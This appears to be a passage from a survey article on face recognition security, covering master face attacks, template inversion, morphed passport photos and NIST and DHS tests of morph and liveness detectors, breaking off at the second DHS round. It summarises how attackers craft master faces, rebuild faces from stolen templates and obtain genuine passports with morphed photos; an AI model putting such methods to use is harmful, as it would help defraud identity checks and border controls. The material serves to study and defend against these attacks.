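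Both figures come from Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), who doubted in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* that the attacks would work elsewhere. Shmelkin and colleagues had used three matchers from 2009 to 2017. Terhörst and colleagues ran both groups' published master faces on six matchers from 2019 to 2021, using three collections covering more than 8,000 people in total. At an FMR of 0.1%, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people. A person counted as matched if any of their photos matched, so even the highest figure is close to what an ordinary stranger's face would achieve. The master faces did no better on LFW than on the other collections, although both groups had used large parts of LFW to create them. The attacks therefore seem to have failed because of the change of matcher rather than the change of people.

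Terhörst and colleagues also argue from theory that people whose embeddings crowd into one part of the space should already match each other, and that modern training methods push different people apart. They therefore consider a perfect matcher, which always places different people too far apart to match, and ask what share of them one master face could match. With the threshold in their example, a circle has room for 16 people and a master face can match two of them, or 12.5%. On a sphere the share drops to 7.5%. With each added dimension, the number of people who fit grows faster than the number one master face can match, so the share becomes negligible at the 128 or 512 dimensions that matchers use.

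They could solve the problem directly only for three to ten dimensions. They extrapolated the rest and recommend using those results only as a guide to magnitude. The assumption of perfect separation matters more, because master faces exploit real matchers' failure to achieve it. The experiment also doesn't rule out master faces for newer matchers, since nobody had optimised the tested faces for those matchers. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) produced master faces for more recent matchers and for others that compare three-dimensional scans.

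### Buying access to the target's matcher

The debate then shifted to whether an attacker could optimise a face for a matcher he cannot inspect. Paik and Hwang (2026), with two co-authors at Hanyang University in Seoul, argue in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that he often can, because he can buy access to the same matcher. Many companies rent face recognition from a provider such as Amazon, and which provider they use is often public. The attacker can open his own account there and get similarity scores for any photos he chooses. The target system then only has to return a yes or no, not a score.

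An attacker can use the scores to reconstruct the positions of the provider's embeddings, except for a rotation, just as someone who knows the distances between enough cities can draw an accurate map without knowing which way is north. Rotation doesn't change which areas are crowded, so this is enough to find the best places for a set of master faces. The researchers then rebuilt a face image for each place. The whole process cost about $100 when used against Amazon's service.

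The table gives the share of 10,572 people who matched at least one of the attacker's images at an FMR of 0.01%. ElasticFace is an open-source matcher from 2021. For the last column, the researchers optimised the faces on a different open-source matcher and made no queries to the target.

| Target | Tries | Random faces | Master faces for this matcher | Master faces for another matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
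| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.055% | 0.445% | 0.171% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.331% | 2.197% | 1.639% |
| Amazon | 5 | 0.055% | 0.158% | 0.189% |
| Amazon | 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 0.568% |

Buying access clearly helped with 30 tries. With five tries on Amazon, the faces from another matcher did slightly better, but only by about three people. The last column also qualifies the result of Terhörst and colleagues. Some master faces do transfer to modern matchers, where they did roughly two to five times as well as random faces. The advantage isn't reliable, because with five tries on Amazon and photos from LFW, they did slightly worse than random faces.

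Paik and Hwang report an improvement of up to 9.5 times, from 0.008% to 0.076% at an FMR of 0.001%. LFW has only 13,233 photos, so 0.076% can't represent more than about ten successes. Their figures also come from the settings that gave the attack its best results, which makes them somewhat optimistic for the attacker.

Modern matchers seem more resistant than the older ones that Shmelkin and colleagues attacked. When the Hanyang researchers had full access to a recent matcher, five master faces together matched 1.9% of LFW photos at an FMR of 0.1%. With one of the older matchers, a single face could match more than 20% of the people in the same collection at the same FMR. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

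Even the improved attack will nearly always fail against a single account, but the risk grows when one input can match anyone in a gallery. The formula for repeated tries also applies here, with p as the share of people matched and n as the number enrolled, assuming that matches with different people are independent. For an office door that recognises any of 500 employees, the five-try figures for Amazon give a 24% chance of a match with random faces and 55% with master faces.

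The master faces in this experiment looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnic groups. A guard who compared the image with the account holder's photo would therefore often notice a mismatch, even though the matcher accepted the image. The researchers attribute the faces' appearance to their reconstruction method, which builds each picture from directions in the embedding space that it learned from web photos, where white men are overrepresented.

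These faces were also submitted as image files. A real attacker would have to show them to a camera, or bypass the camera and feed them in directly, and get through liveness detection. The researchers suggest that providers add a little random noise to their scores to make them less useful to an attacker. Their results give this some support, because the attack was weaker on Amazon, where they could only approximately convert confidence scores into similarities.

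### Rebuilding a face from scores

If the target system returns match scores, an attacker can use hill climbing to try to impersonate a specific person without having a picture of them. He submits an image, changes it slightly, resubmits it, and keeps the change if the score rises. After enough rounds, the image may pass the threshold.

A cosine similarity score gives the angle between the victim's template and the embedding of the submitted image. With scores for enough different images, newer methods can estimate the template's position without proceeding step by step, then generate a face for that position. Kim and colleagues published such an attack in 2024, and the Hanyang researchers used it to turn their chosen positions into faces.

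Both approaches fail if the system returns only a yes or no and limits the number of tries. Paik and Hwang consider access to a target's scores unrealistic for an ordinary user, though an insider, such as a developer of the service, might have it.

### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

An attacker who has stolen a template can try to rebuild the face from it instead of searching for an input that matches. The template is an embedding, a list of numbers much shorter than the photo, and for a long time it was unclear how much of the face it preserved. Template inversion tests this by training a second neural network to turn templates back into photos. The attacker runs the matcher's embedding network f on many public photos, then trains the inverter g to make g(f(x)) as similar as possible to each photo x. The attacker has to be able to run f, for example by buying the software, but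 doesn't need its parameters.

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried this on FaceNet in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. They compared each rebuilt face either with the photo behind the stolen template or with another photo of the same person. The second test is harder, and it applies when the victim has enrolled again or uses a second service with the same matcher. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces accepted at an FMR of 0.1%. FRGC is a collection of frontal photos taken under various lighting conditions.

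| Compared with | LFW | FRGC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt face, photo behind the template | 95.20% | 73.76% |
| Rebuilt face, another photo | 58.05% | 38.39% |
| Genuine photo, another photo | 97.33% | 94.30% |

An earlier method reached only 19.76% on LFW in the easier test, so most of the threat came from better inverters. The measure of similarity used in training also mattered. One version of the inverter reached 37.09% on LFW in the harder test when trained by comparing photos pixel by pixel, and 58.05% when trained by comparing higher-level features of the images.

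The best results on LFW and FRGC come from different inverters. An inverter trained on web photos did best on LFW, which also consists of web photos, but reached only about 31% on FRGC in the easier test. One trained on studio portraits reached 73.76% in that same test. An attacker would have to guess which kind of photos the target system holds, and could expect the best results only if the guess was correct.

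A rebuilt face can also be used to identify someone. Mai and colleagues used rebuilt faces to search a gallery of 994 photos, and 92.84% of the searches returned the right person, even though the templates came from different photos than those in the gallery. A leaked database of templates is therefore not anonymous, even if it contains no names.

These tests submitted the rebuilt faces to FaceNet, the matcher that had produced the templates. More recent research has focused on producing realistic images that other matchers also accept. Shahreza and Marcel (2023) trained a network to turn a template into an input for an existing face generator, which fills in the details from what it has learned about faces. They also developed versions that reconstruct the face in three dimensions. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, argue that earlier methods lose detail in the eyes, nose and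 mouth. They add information about these features from CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, and report that other matchers accept their rebuilt faces more often than those from earlier attacks.

*LBFTI* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the rebuilt face passes both the matcher that produced the template and one that was not used to train the inverter. *GMoE-FTI* (October 2026) aims for a universal inverter that divides the work among several specialised sub-networks. A company whose templates leak can switch to another matcher and enrol its customers again if the rebuilt faces work only on the original one. If they work on other matchers too, the leak endangers the same people's accounts elsewhere.

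Researchers disagree about how likely template theft is. *LBFTI* lists database leaks, insiders and intercepted transmissions as realistic sources of templates. Paik and Hwang, citing NIST and ISO/IEC standards, say that direct exposure of templates is often considered unrealistic in operational scenarios. That may be fair for one attacker trying to get through one door, but a single breach can expose everyone in a database, and the victims can't change their faces as they would a password.

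### Protecting templates

Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can easily reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes the typed password and checks that the result is identical to the stored hash. This doesn't work for faces, because two photos of one person never give exactly the same embedding, and a good hash function turns a tiny difference in the input into a completely different output. With ordinary encryption, the system has to decrypt the template before comparing it, so it needs to guard the key, and the template is exposed during the comparison. Some phones keep the key and the template in a separate protected chip. In 2017 Mai and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, almost all vendors stored face templates without any protection.

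Template protection schemes try to hide the template while tolerating small differences between photos. One approach, the fuzzy extractor, derives the same secret key from any two sufficiently similar embeddings, and the system stores only a hash of the key and some auxiliary data. Mai and colleagues judged the best schemes of the time far from practical because of their severe trade-off between security and accuracy.

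Some of that trade-off follows from the false match rate. At a rate of 0.01%, about one stranger in 10,000 will match, which makes a face roughly as hard to guess as a four-digit PIN. A thief who has the protected database can try faces on his own computer, where nobody limits the number of attempts. The public collection that Paik and Hwang used to compute their master faces contains 93,431 people, so trying them all would almost certainly turn up a match for a typical victim, and master faces would shorten the search. The matching face could open the account even if it looked nothing like the victim.

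A lower FMR makes guessing harder, but it also means more genuine users are wrongly rejected, and in the makeup study that increase was steep. Adding a secret key or password to the scheme stops the guessing unless the thief has that secret too.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, avoids most of the loss of accuracy because it produces nearly the same similarity score as comparing unencrypted templates. It takes more computing power, and someone still has to hold the key that decrypts the result.

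## Morphed passport photos: NIST's tests since 2018

In a morphing attack, someone blends photos of two people into a single face, and one of the two applies for a passport with it. The passport office then issues a genuine document that both can use. Unlike a thief who steals an existing template, the attacker gets the office to create the reference.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described the attack in a 2014 conference paper, *The Magic Passport*. An accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport in his own name, using a morphed photo that resembles him well enough. The passport passes every check of its paper, printing and chip because nothing about it is forged. A second person who needs another identity, perhaps because the police are looking for him, then shows it at the border, where a guard or an automated gate compares him with the photo. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation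 (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for passport and border agencies, calls this a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. The attack is possible wherever applicants can supply their own photos.

Criminals already sell such passports. At a 2022 conference, Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry described several passengers on one flight who had passed through automated gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard caught one of them. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, the travellers had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros and wanted refugee status in Canada. *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch, 2025) cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months. Ngan and Grother note that ordinary border and immigration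 work exposed the known cases, and that the true number is hard to estimate without technical ways to detect morphs.

### Why one photo can match two people

Simple morphing software finds corresponding points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, shifts both faces until the points coincide, and averages the colours. To see why the result can match both people, suppose that their embeddings a and b have a cosine similarity of c, and that the morph's embedding m points exactly halfway between them. Then:

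cos(m, a) = cos(m, b) = √((1 + c) / 2)

For two unrelated people, c is close to 0, so the morph scores 0.71 against each of the original photos. At the border, the gate takes a new photo, which differs a little from the original. If a new photo of a genuine traveller typically scores 0.8 against his own passport photo, the morph scores about 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. A matcher with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both travellers.

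These numbers are invented, and real morphs don't land exactly halfway, but the geometry helps explain what testers see. Two people who look alike make a better morph. If c is 0.3, the score at the border rises from 0.57 to 0.64. A matcher that handles new photos of the same person better also gives morphs higher scores. If it raises the typical genuine score from 0.8 to 0.95 while the threshold stays the same, the score of the first morph rises from 0.57 to 0.67.

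The tolerance that helps a matcher recognise genuine users in new photos also makes it more likely to accept a morph, which Busch calls the morphing attack paradox. Copies of the right person's face held up to a camera benefit from this tolerance too, but a morph is only half that person's face.

### Matchers and the share of morphs they accept

A morph is fully successful only if both people can use it. Testers therefore report the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both contributors. If morph i scores sᵢ₁ against a new photo of one person and sᵢ₂ against a new photo of the other, then for M morphs and a threshold T:

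MMPMR(T) = (1/M) Σ H(min(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂) − T)

H is the same function as in the liveness detection formulas, so the sum counts the morphs whose lower score reaches the threshold. Suppose four morphs have the score pairs 0.71 and 0.64, 0.80 and 0.45, 0.58 and 0.55, and 0.42 and 0.39. At a threshold of 0.5, five of the eight comparisons succeed, but only two of the four morphs match both people, so the MMPMR is 50%.

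Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, plotted this rate for recent matchers against the false non-match rate (FNMR) on ordinary photos, with every threshold set to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%. They picked out four of the matchers:

| Matcher | Genuine pairs rejected (FNMR) | Morphs matching both people (MMPMR) |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1% | 24% |
| An ordinary matcher, for contrast | 1.2% | 39% |
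| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam_001, designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The paradox does not always hold, since cybercore-002 beat the ordinary matcher on both measures. But the matcher that best resisted morphs also rejected one in nine genuine users, too many for any airport to accept.

Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results that Ngan presented in May 2026 at an online workshop of the European Association for Biometrics. They covered five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years, the developers' matchers came to reject far fewer genuine users, but their resistance to morphs improved little, if at all.

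Annalisa Franco, one of the three researchers behind *The Magic Passport*, was a little more hopeful the day before. Her preliminary results, summarised in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, suggest that matchers are getting better at resisting morphs, although the morphs are improving too. She used morphing attack potential, a measure from the new standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 that records how many photos of the contributors a morph matches and on how many different matchers. A morph that works repeatedly on many systems therefore ranks above one that works only once. The two findings use different measures and needn't contradict each other, but NIST's covers a longer period.

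Ngan hopes that the morphing problem will go away by itself if developers concentrate on telling twins apart. This makes sense, because a matcher that can do so must pick up small differences between similar faces, and a morph differs from both contributors in small ways. But matchers are still a long way from this. Busch gives the example of Ngan and her sister, whom matchers from Idemia and Paravision took for the same person, with scores that fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers would reach.

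### Detection from one photo or two

Until matchers can reject morphs, someone has to detect them separately. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photo, looking for traces of blending such as odd edges around the iris or nostrils and inconsistent skin texture. A passport office can run it on a new application, when it may have no other photo of the applicant.

A two-image detector, which specialists call differential, also uses a photo known to be genuine, such as one just taken by a border gate. In the version Busch describes, a classifier uses the embeddings of both photos, each with 512 numbers, to decide whether the suspect photo is a morph. A matcher reduces the same two embeddings to a single score, which ageing or bad light can lower as much as morphing can. The classifier has all the numbers, so it can learn how the differences caused by morphing tend to differ from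 those caused by ageing or lighting.

The second photo also makes it possible to reverse the blend. If a morph is half A and half B, then doubling it and subtracting A leaves B. Real morphs can't be separated this exactly, so researchers train neural networks to recover B. NIST recently added a track for this "demorphing" to *FATE MORPH*, its ongoing test of morph detection. Demorphing could help an investigator more than an alarm alone, because it produces a face to look for. Other researchers are working with the short videos that some gates record, so that a detector can discount blurred or badly lit frames. A 2026 competition for such methods drew 24 valid entries.

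The standard ISO/IEC 20059 defines two error rates for all these detectors:

- The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs that the detector classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine photos that it classifies as morphs.

They work the same way as the attack miss rate and false alarm rate for liveness detection, and until June 2025 NIST also used the liveness names, APCER and BPCER, for morphs.

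### How NIST tests the detectors

NIST opened its test in June 2018. Developers anywhere can submit compiled software for free, and NIST runs it on its own computers. NIST keeps many of the test images private so that developers can't train on them. Some of the morphing methods are public and others are secret.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, sorted the morphs into three tiers. The lowest tier held 1,183 morphs from a public website, with visible flaws. For the middle tier, NIST and its partners used automated methods from academic research, which can produce thousands of morphs. The top tier included 323 handmade morphs, created with commercial tools, that showed very few visible traces of editing. Nearly all the morphs for which NIST knew the proportions blended the two contributors' faces equally.

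The team measured false alarms on about a million police mugshots and 872,000 visa photos. That many genuine photos are enough to measure a low false alarm rate precisely, but only for that kind of photo. One detector, at the threshold its developer had chosen, wrongly flagged 18% of the mugshots and 56% of the visa photos. An agency that copies a threshold from a published test could therefore get far more false alarms than it expects.

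NIST adds morphs to its test as new techniques emerge. By 2022 the test included faces blended by a generative neural network, and Ngan reported at a 2026 workshop that NIST had added two types made with diffusion models, which many image generators use. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology said at the same workshop that diffusion morphs avoid flaws that older methods leave behind and are the hardest to detect.

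### The results in 2020

In the July 2020 edition, nearly every single-image detector missed more than 88% of the morphs in every set when the false alarm rate was 1%. Ngan and colleagues concluded that the technology was still at an early stage. By then, only universities had submitted software.

The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one set. NIST's partners had produced that set with a method from the same university, and the detector had apparently learned the traces the method leaves. It had not memorised the faces, because NIST had kept the source photos secret. At the same false alarm rate, the detector missed nearly all of the crude morphs from the website and nearly all of another automated set.

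Detectors did worse on photos that had been printed and scanned. Many countries accept applications by post, and an officer scans the paper photo. Printing and scanning remove almost all the digital traces of manipulation. Most detectors flagged nearly every scanned photo as a morph, genuine or not. The Bologna detector's miss rate on morphs from the method it handled best rose by 49% (presumably percentage points) after printing and scanning. NIST had only 61 such morphs, too few for an exact figure but enough to show that a detector that works on digital files may fail on scanned prints.

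Two-image detectors also missed most morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. At 10%, the best of them, from Hochschule Darmstadt, missed no more than 16% of morphs in any of the six sets NIST tried, but no border agency could use it at that setting. In Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*, Ngan said an earlier poll had shown that system owners wanted a false alarm rate below 1%, and she worried that they would switch the detectors off if the rate was higher.

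### Progress on the same morphs, and on new ones

The results on the 323 handmade morphs come close to a proper time series, because NIST kept the morphs, the million mugshots and the 1% false alarm rate fixed while the software changed. The table shows the lowest miss rate any detector had reached by each date, based on figures from Ngan and colleagues' 2022 presentation.

| Date | Best single-image detector | Best two-image detector |
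|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 100% | 100% |
| September 2021 | 98.5% | 100% |
| November 2022 | 95.4% | 35.7% |

Nearly all the progress came from one two-image detector by secunet, a German security company. The next best two-image detector still missed 97.5% of morphs. With 323 morphs, chance could shift the 35.7% by about five percentage points either way, which is small compared with the improvement. On other types of morph, secunet's detector missed between 9% and 36%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, however, it missed every morph.

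Later versions have done better, according to secunet. The company reports that its detector caught 82% of the manually made, high-quality morphs in NIST's test at a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%. If these are the same 323 morphs, the miss rate has halved since 2022. The company selected these figures from NIST's results, and the category it chose may well suit its software.

NIST's current leaderboard, last updated on 9 January 2026, ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photos, a stricter setting than the earlier 1%. The latest addition is another version of secunet's detector, and recent entrants include Vision-Box and a Fraunhofer institute. The stricter setting is a sign of progress, since most detectors from 2020 would have missed close to 100% of morphs in every column. However, readers cannot compare the leaderboard's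 scores directly with the older results.

In May 2026, Ngan said that one of the leading two-image detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm in every hundred genuine photos. She considers the best detectors very close to being useful in operation.

The 72% catch rate from 2026 isn't directly comparable with the rate of under 12% from 2020. The 2020 figure is for detectors that saw only the suspect photo, while the 2026 detector also has a genuine photo to compare it with. The morphs have changed as well, and Biometric Update's account doesn't specify which of them the 72% refers to, so it may describe a difficult type rather than the average. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts* reports that, in NIST's figures of August 2025, two-image detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs with 1% false alarms.

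Single-image detectors have improved much less evenly. In the same August 2025 figures, they caught up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on, but under 40% of those from unfamiliar software. The Bologna result showed the same pattern five years earlier. In 2026, Ngan still listed unfamiliar morph types as a challenge for single-image detectors. This weakness matters most at the passport office, where a first-time applicant may have no earlier photo on file for comparison.

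### One million applications

The value of a detector that catches 72% of morphs depends on how rare morphs are. If a passport office receives a million applications in a year and 100 of them contain a morph, the detector catches 72 morphs and misses 28. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine photos, or about 10,000, so only one flagged photo in 140 is a morph.

The same calculation for other published figures shows how false alarms increase as more morphs are caught. The last row uses the target of iMARS, a European research project that aimed for a miss rate under 10% with no more than 6% false alarms. The project's partners met that target in all the benchmarks on the University of Bologna's test platform, according to Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging*.

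| Detector | Morphs caught | False alarms | Flagged photos per morph caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngan's example, 72% at 1% | 72 | 9,999 | 140 |
| secunet, 82% at about 1% | 82 | 9,999 | 123 |
| secunet, 94% at about 4% | 94 | 39,996 | 426 |
| iMARS target, 90% at 6% | 90 | 59,994 | 668 |

Secunet's detector catches 12 more morphs at the looser setting than at the stricter one, but it also raises about 30,000 more false alarms, or 2,500 for each extra morph. A project can therefore meet its research target and still produce a detector that raises too many false alarms for a passport office to use.

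The assumption of 100 morphs is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10,000 of the million applications contained morphs, the detector in Ngan's example would catch 7,200 and raise 9,900 false alarms, so 42% of the flagged photos would be morphs. A country targeted by organised smugglers might be closer to this case than to the first.

The example also makes the detector look better than it may be in practice, because Ngan's figure is for a two-image detector, which works best with a live photo. For a renewal, the office can use the applicant's earlier passport photo as the second image, but that photo could also be a morph, and it may be ten years old. For a first application by post, there may be no second image.

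### Background pilots and investigations

Ngan proposes that agencies start by running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so that false alarms don't delay applicants. Checking the 10,071 flagged photos in the example at 15 minutes each would take one employee about 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half, which is manageable for an office that handles a million applications.

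A pilot would also give agencies their first real estimate of how common morphs are. If the detector caught 72% of all morphs and investigators confirmed 36, the true number would be about 50. This assumes that real morphs are as easy to detect as NIST's and that investigators recognise every morph they examine.

The second condition is not certain to hold. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the May 2026 workshop that untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as photos of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved their performance by only about 10%, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living did no better than the public. A border guard may notice an odd patch on a forehead, but a good morph looks like an ordinary passport photo. Robertson recommends selecting officers with an unusual natural talent for faces instead of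 relying on training.

Ngan and Grother's guidance of August 2025 therefore gives investigators several other kinds of evidence. They can check the image file's metadata for dates or editing software that contradict the applicant's account, although a careful attacker will have altered it. They can look for scars, moles or ear shapes that appear in only one of two photos. For a renewal, they can also search the office's database with the new photo. A genuine applicant's earlier photos should match with very high scores, while a morph will return photos of one or both contributors with high but noticeably lower scores. The 2022 presentation found this approach promising for renewals but ineffective for first applications, because neither person is necessarily in the database.

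At the border, an officer can take a second, better photo of the traveller and compare three pairs of images: the passport photo with the gate photo, the passport photo with the new one, and the gate photo with the new one. If the gate photo was just poor quality, the new one should match the passport well. If the new photo matches the gate photo but still scores poorly against a recently issued passport, the passport photo is probably the problem. Surgery or an injury could also lower the score, so Ngan and Grother treat a low score as a reason to investigate further.

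A morph detector is harder to use at an automated gate than in a back office. At a gate, a false alarm rate of 1% would stop one honest traveller in every hundred, in addition to those the matcher already rejects. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport could compensate by making its matcher slightly less strict and accepting that a few more impostors will get through. However, a lower matching threshold also lets in more morphs, which the detector would then have to catch. Their other suggestion, which has fewer drawbacks, is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos themselves.

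### Taking the photo at the passport office

The surest defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photos. If an officer photographs the applicant at the counter and sends the image straight to the database, nobody has a chance to blend it with another face. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues cited Norway and Sweden as examples of this live enrolment, with Germany to follow in 2025. Unlike a detector, live enrolment doesn't depend on which morphing method the attacker uses, so new image generators don't weaken it.

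Live enrolment requires everyone to appear in person, which can mean a long journey. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising trained and vetted photographers in town halls or post offices, who would send the photos directly to the passport office over a secure connection. Live enrolment also does nothing about morphs already in circulation. A ten-year passport issued just before the change would remain usable for the whole decade, and one country's live enrolment doesn't protect its borders against passports from another that still accepts photos by post. Border agencies will need detectors for years even if every passport office adopts live enrolment now.

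Some countries store fingerprints or iris images in the passport, usually after collecting them in person. Checking one of these as well as the face at the gate makes a morphed photo much less useful. Ngan mentioned Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of combining several biometrics.

Where staff can't be present, an office can install photo booths that encrypt each picture and send it directly to the agency, or offer a secure phone app. Ngan and Grother trust these less than an attended counter. An applicant alone in a booth could hold up a tablet showing the morph, and the booth would photograph the screen, sign the image and deliver it as a trusted portrait unless its liveness detection caught the attack.

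## Photos, screens and masks: the NIST and DHS liveness tests

Photo booths, banking apps and automated gates depend on liveness detection to reject pictures and masks, since the matcher will usually accept a good copy of a face. Two US government bodies have tested liveness detectors on a large scale. NIST tested passive software in 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has completed two rounds of broader tests and announced a third in September 2026.

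### Signs of a live face

A passive detector has to find signs of an attack in an ordinary photo or video. Prints and screens are flat, have limited resolution and reflect light differently from skin. A silicone mask has depth, but its texture and its fit around the eyes and mouth may reveal it. Developers usually train a neural network on genuine samples and attacks and let it find the differences. The network may learn to rely on something other than the face, such as the edge of a tablet or the fingers holding it.

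A printed photo can't respond to an active detector's prompts. A recording of the victim may contain a blink or a turn of the head, but to pass, it would have to show the right movements in the right order. If an app asks for three movements and picks each at random from four, there are 64 possible sequences, and a fixed recording fits only one of them. Prompts are less effective against masks, because the wearer can turn his head when asked. Following the prompts also takes honest users time and effort.

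Special hardware provides further evidence. A depth sensor can detect that a photo is flat, and some systems use near-infrared or flashing lights. Ngan and colleagues point out that such hardware works only if the system's owner controls the device that takes the picture. A passport office that receives a portrait taken with a shop's ordinary camera has only the image, so it needs passive software.

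### NIST's 2023 test of passive software

In January and February 2023, 45 developers sent NIST 82 prototype detectors. All 82 were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for detecting evasion. NIST ran them on about 20,000 attack samples and 21,000 genuine ones, nearly all still images. Every type of attack was public knowledge, but NIST didn't tell developers which ones it would use. Afterwards it named only the three types that several developers could detect well, to keep developers from tuning their software to the other six.

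The table gives the lowest error rates any detector achieved on still images. "Misses" is the share of attacks missed at a false alarm rate of 1%, and "false alarms" is the false alarm rate at a miss rate of 1%. NIST used four of the attack types only for evasion.

| Attack type | Impersonation: misses | Impersonation: false alarms | Evasion: misses | Evasion: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
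| Type 1 | 7% | 6.9% | 13% | 15.1% |
| Type 2 | – | – | 12% | 3.5% |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 20.0% | 62% | 19.1% |
| Type 5 | – | – | 0% | 0.05% |
| Type 6, protective face mask | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Type 8, print or screen | 0% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Type 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6% | 5.2% |
| Type 9 | – | – | 5.2% | 2.8% |

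Detectors could tell a silicone mask or an ordinary print from a face almost perfectly, but even the best of them could not reliably detect type 4. To catch 99% of type 4 impersonations, a bank would have had to turn away one genuine customer in five.

A bank using any single product would also have done worse than the table shows, because the best results in the first column came from at least four developers. The detector that did best on silicone masks did not do best on any other type.

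In the ordinary print and screen images, the frame of the picture and the hands holding it were usually visible. When NIST used the two zoomed-in versions, which left these out, every detector made more errors, and some made many more. The detectors had apparently been relying on the frame and hands, which an image doesn't always include.

Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation, even in the same images. On the 619 type 4 samples used for both tasks, the lowest miss rate was 13% for impersonation and 62% for evasion. Part of the gap may arise because the best evasion detector was chosen from only 27. But Ngan and colleagues also found differences between the two functions of the same product, and they suspect that developers designed each function to detect particular attacks.

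### Combining several detectors

Since different detectors failed on different attacks, the NIST team also tried adding up the scores of four of the more accurate ones:

S = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

A high score again means a suspicious sample. In an invented example, four detectors give a photo of a screen scores of 0.7, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 1.6. They give a genuine selfie scores of −0.6, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to −1.8. The third detector is wrong about both samples, but the other three scores outweigh its score each time.

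Combining the four detectors beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion. This gain depends on the detectors making different mistakes, and a company would have to license and run all four products to get it. NIST used a fixed set of images, so nobody had the chance to design an attack against the combination.

Video helped only some detectors. The evidence is thin, because the impersonation test had only 79 attack videos, ten of which showed silicone masks. The team also compared false alarm rates across race and sex. The rates varied by detector, but no group consistently had more false alarms than the rest.

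### The first DHS round: people using real phones

NIST's test was repeatable because it used a fixed set of images, but it did not include people picking up a phone and trying to follow instructions. DHS included this step in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), which it ran at the Maryland Test Facility, an independent laboratory. The demonstration had separate tracks for checking identity documents, matching selfies to those documents, and detecting attacks.

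About 660 volunteers took part in the liveness track, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The attacks fell into three classes. Facephi, a participating company, describes class A as prints and images on screens, class B as paper masks and video replays, and class C as sophisticated attacks that require special hardware and a lot of money.

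DHS wanted both error rates to stay below 3%. The table shows how the systems did.

| | 6 active systems | 15 passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users accepted, worst system | 41% | 62% |
| Genuine users accepted, median system | 85% | 100% |
| Systems within the false alarm limit | 0 | 9 |
| Systems that stopped every attack | 2 | 2 |

The two columns come from different kinds of test, which may partly explain why the active systems look much less convenient. Volunteers used the active systems themselves, whereas the passive systems processed selfies that the testers had already collected. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* notes that a failure to respond counted as a false alarm. An active system could therefore lose marks if a volunteer misunderstood a prompt or held the phone badly, a problem that did not arise in the passive tests.

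Active checks were still inconvenient, taking between 22 and nearly 40 seconds on average. The systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Older users were wrongly rejected significantly more often in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone.

Security varied at least as much. Ten of the 12 active combinations met the miss limit for class A attacks, but only six met it for classes B and C. The median miss rate for prints and screens was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them, even though they are the oldest and cheapest attacks and several developers had solved them in NIST's test.

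The four perfect scores are also uncertain. A system that stops all 200 attacks in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1.5%, even against the same kinds of attack.

### The second DHS round: one passive system out of twelve

DHS's next series was the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* reports that in July 2025 DHS invited companies to the liveness track of the first rally, RIVR-1, where the attacks included photographs, displays and face masks. The results appeared in early 2026.

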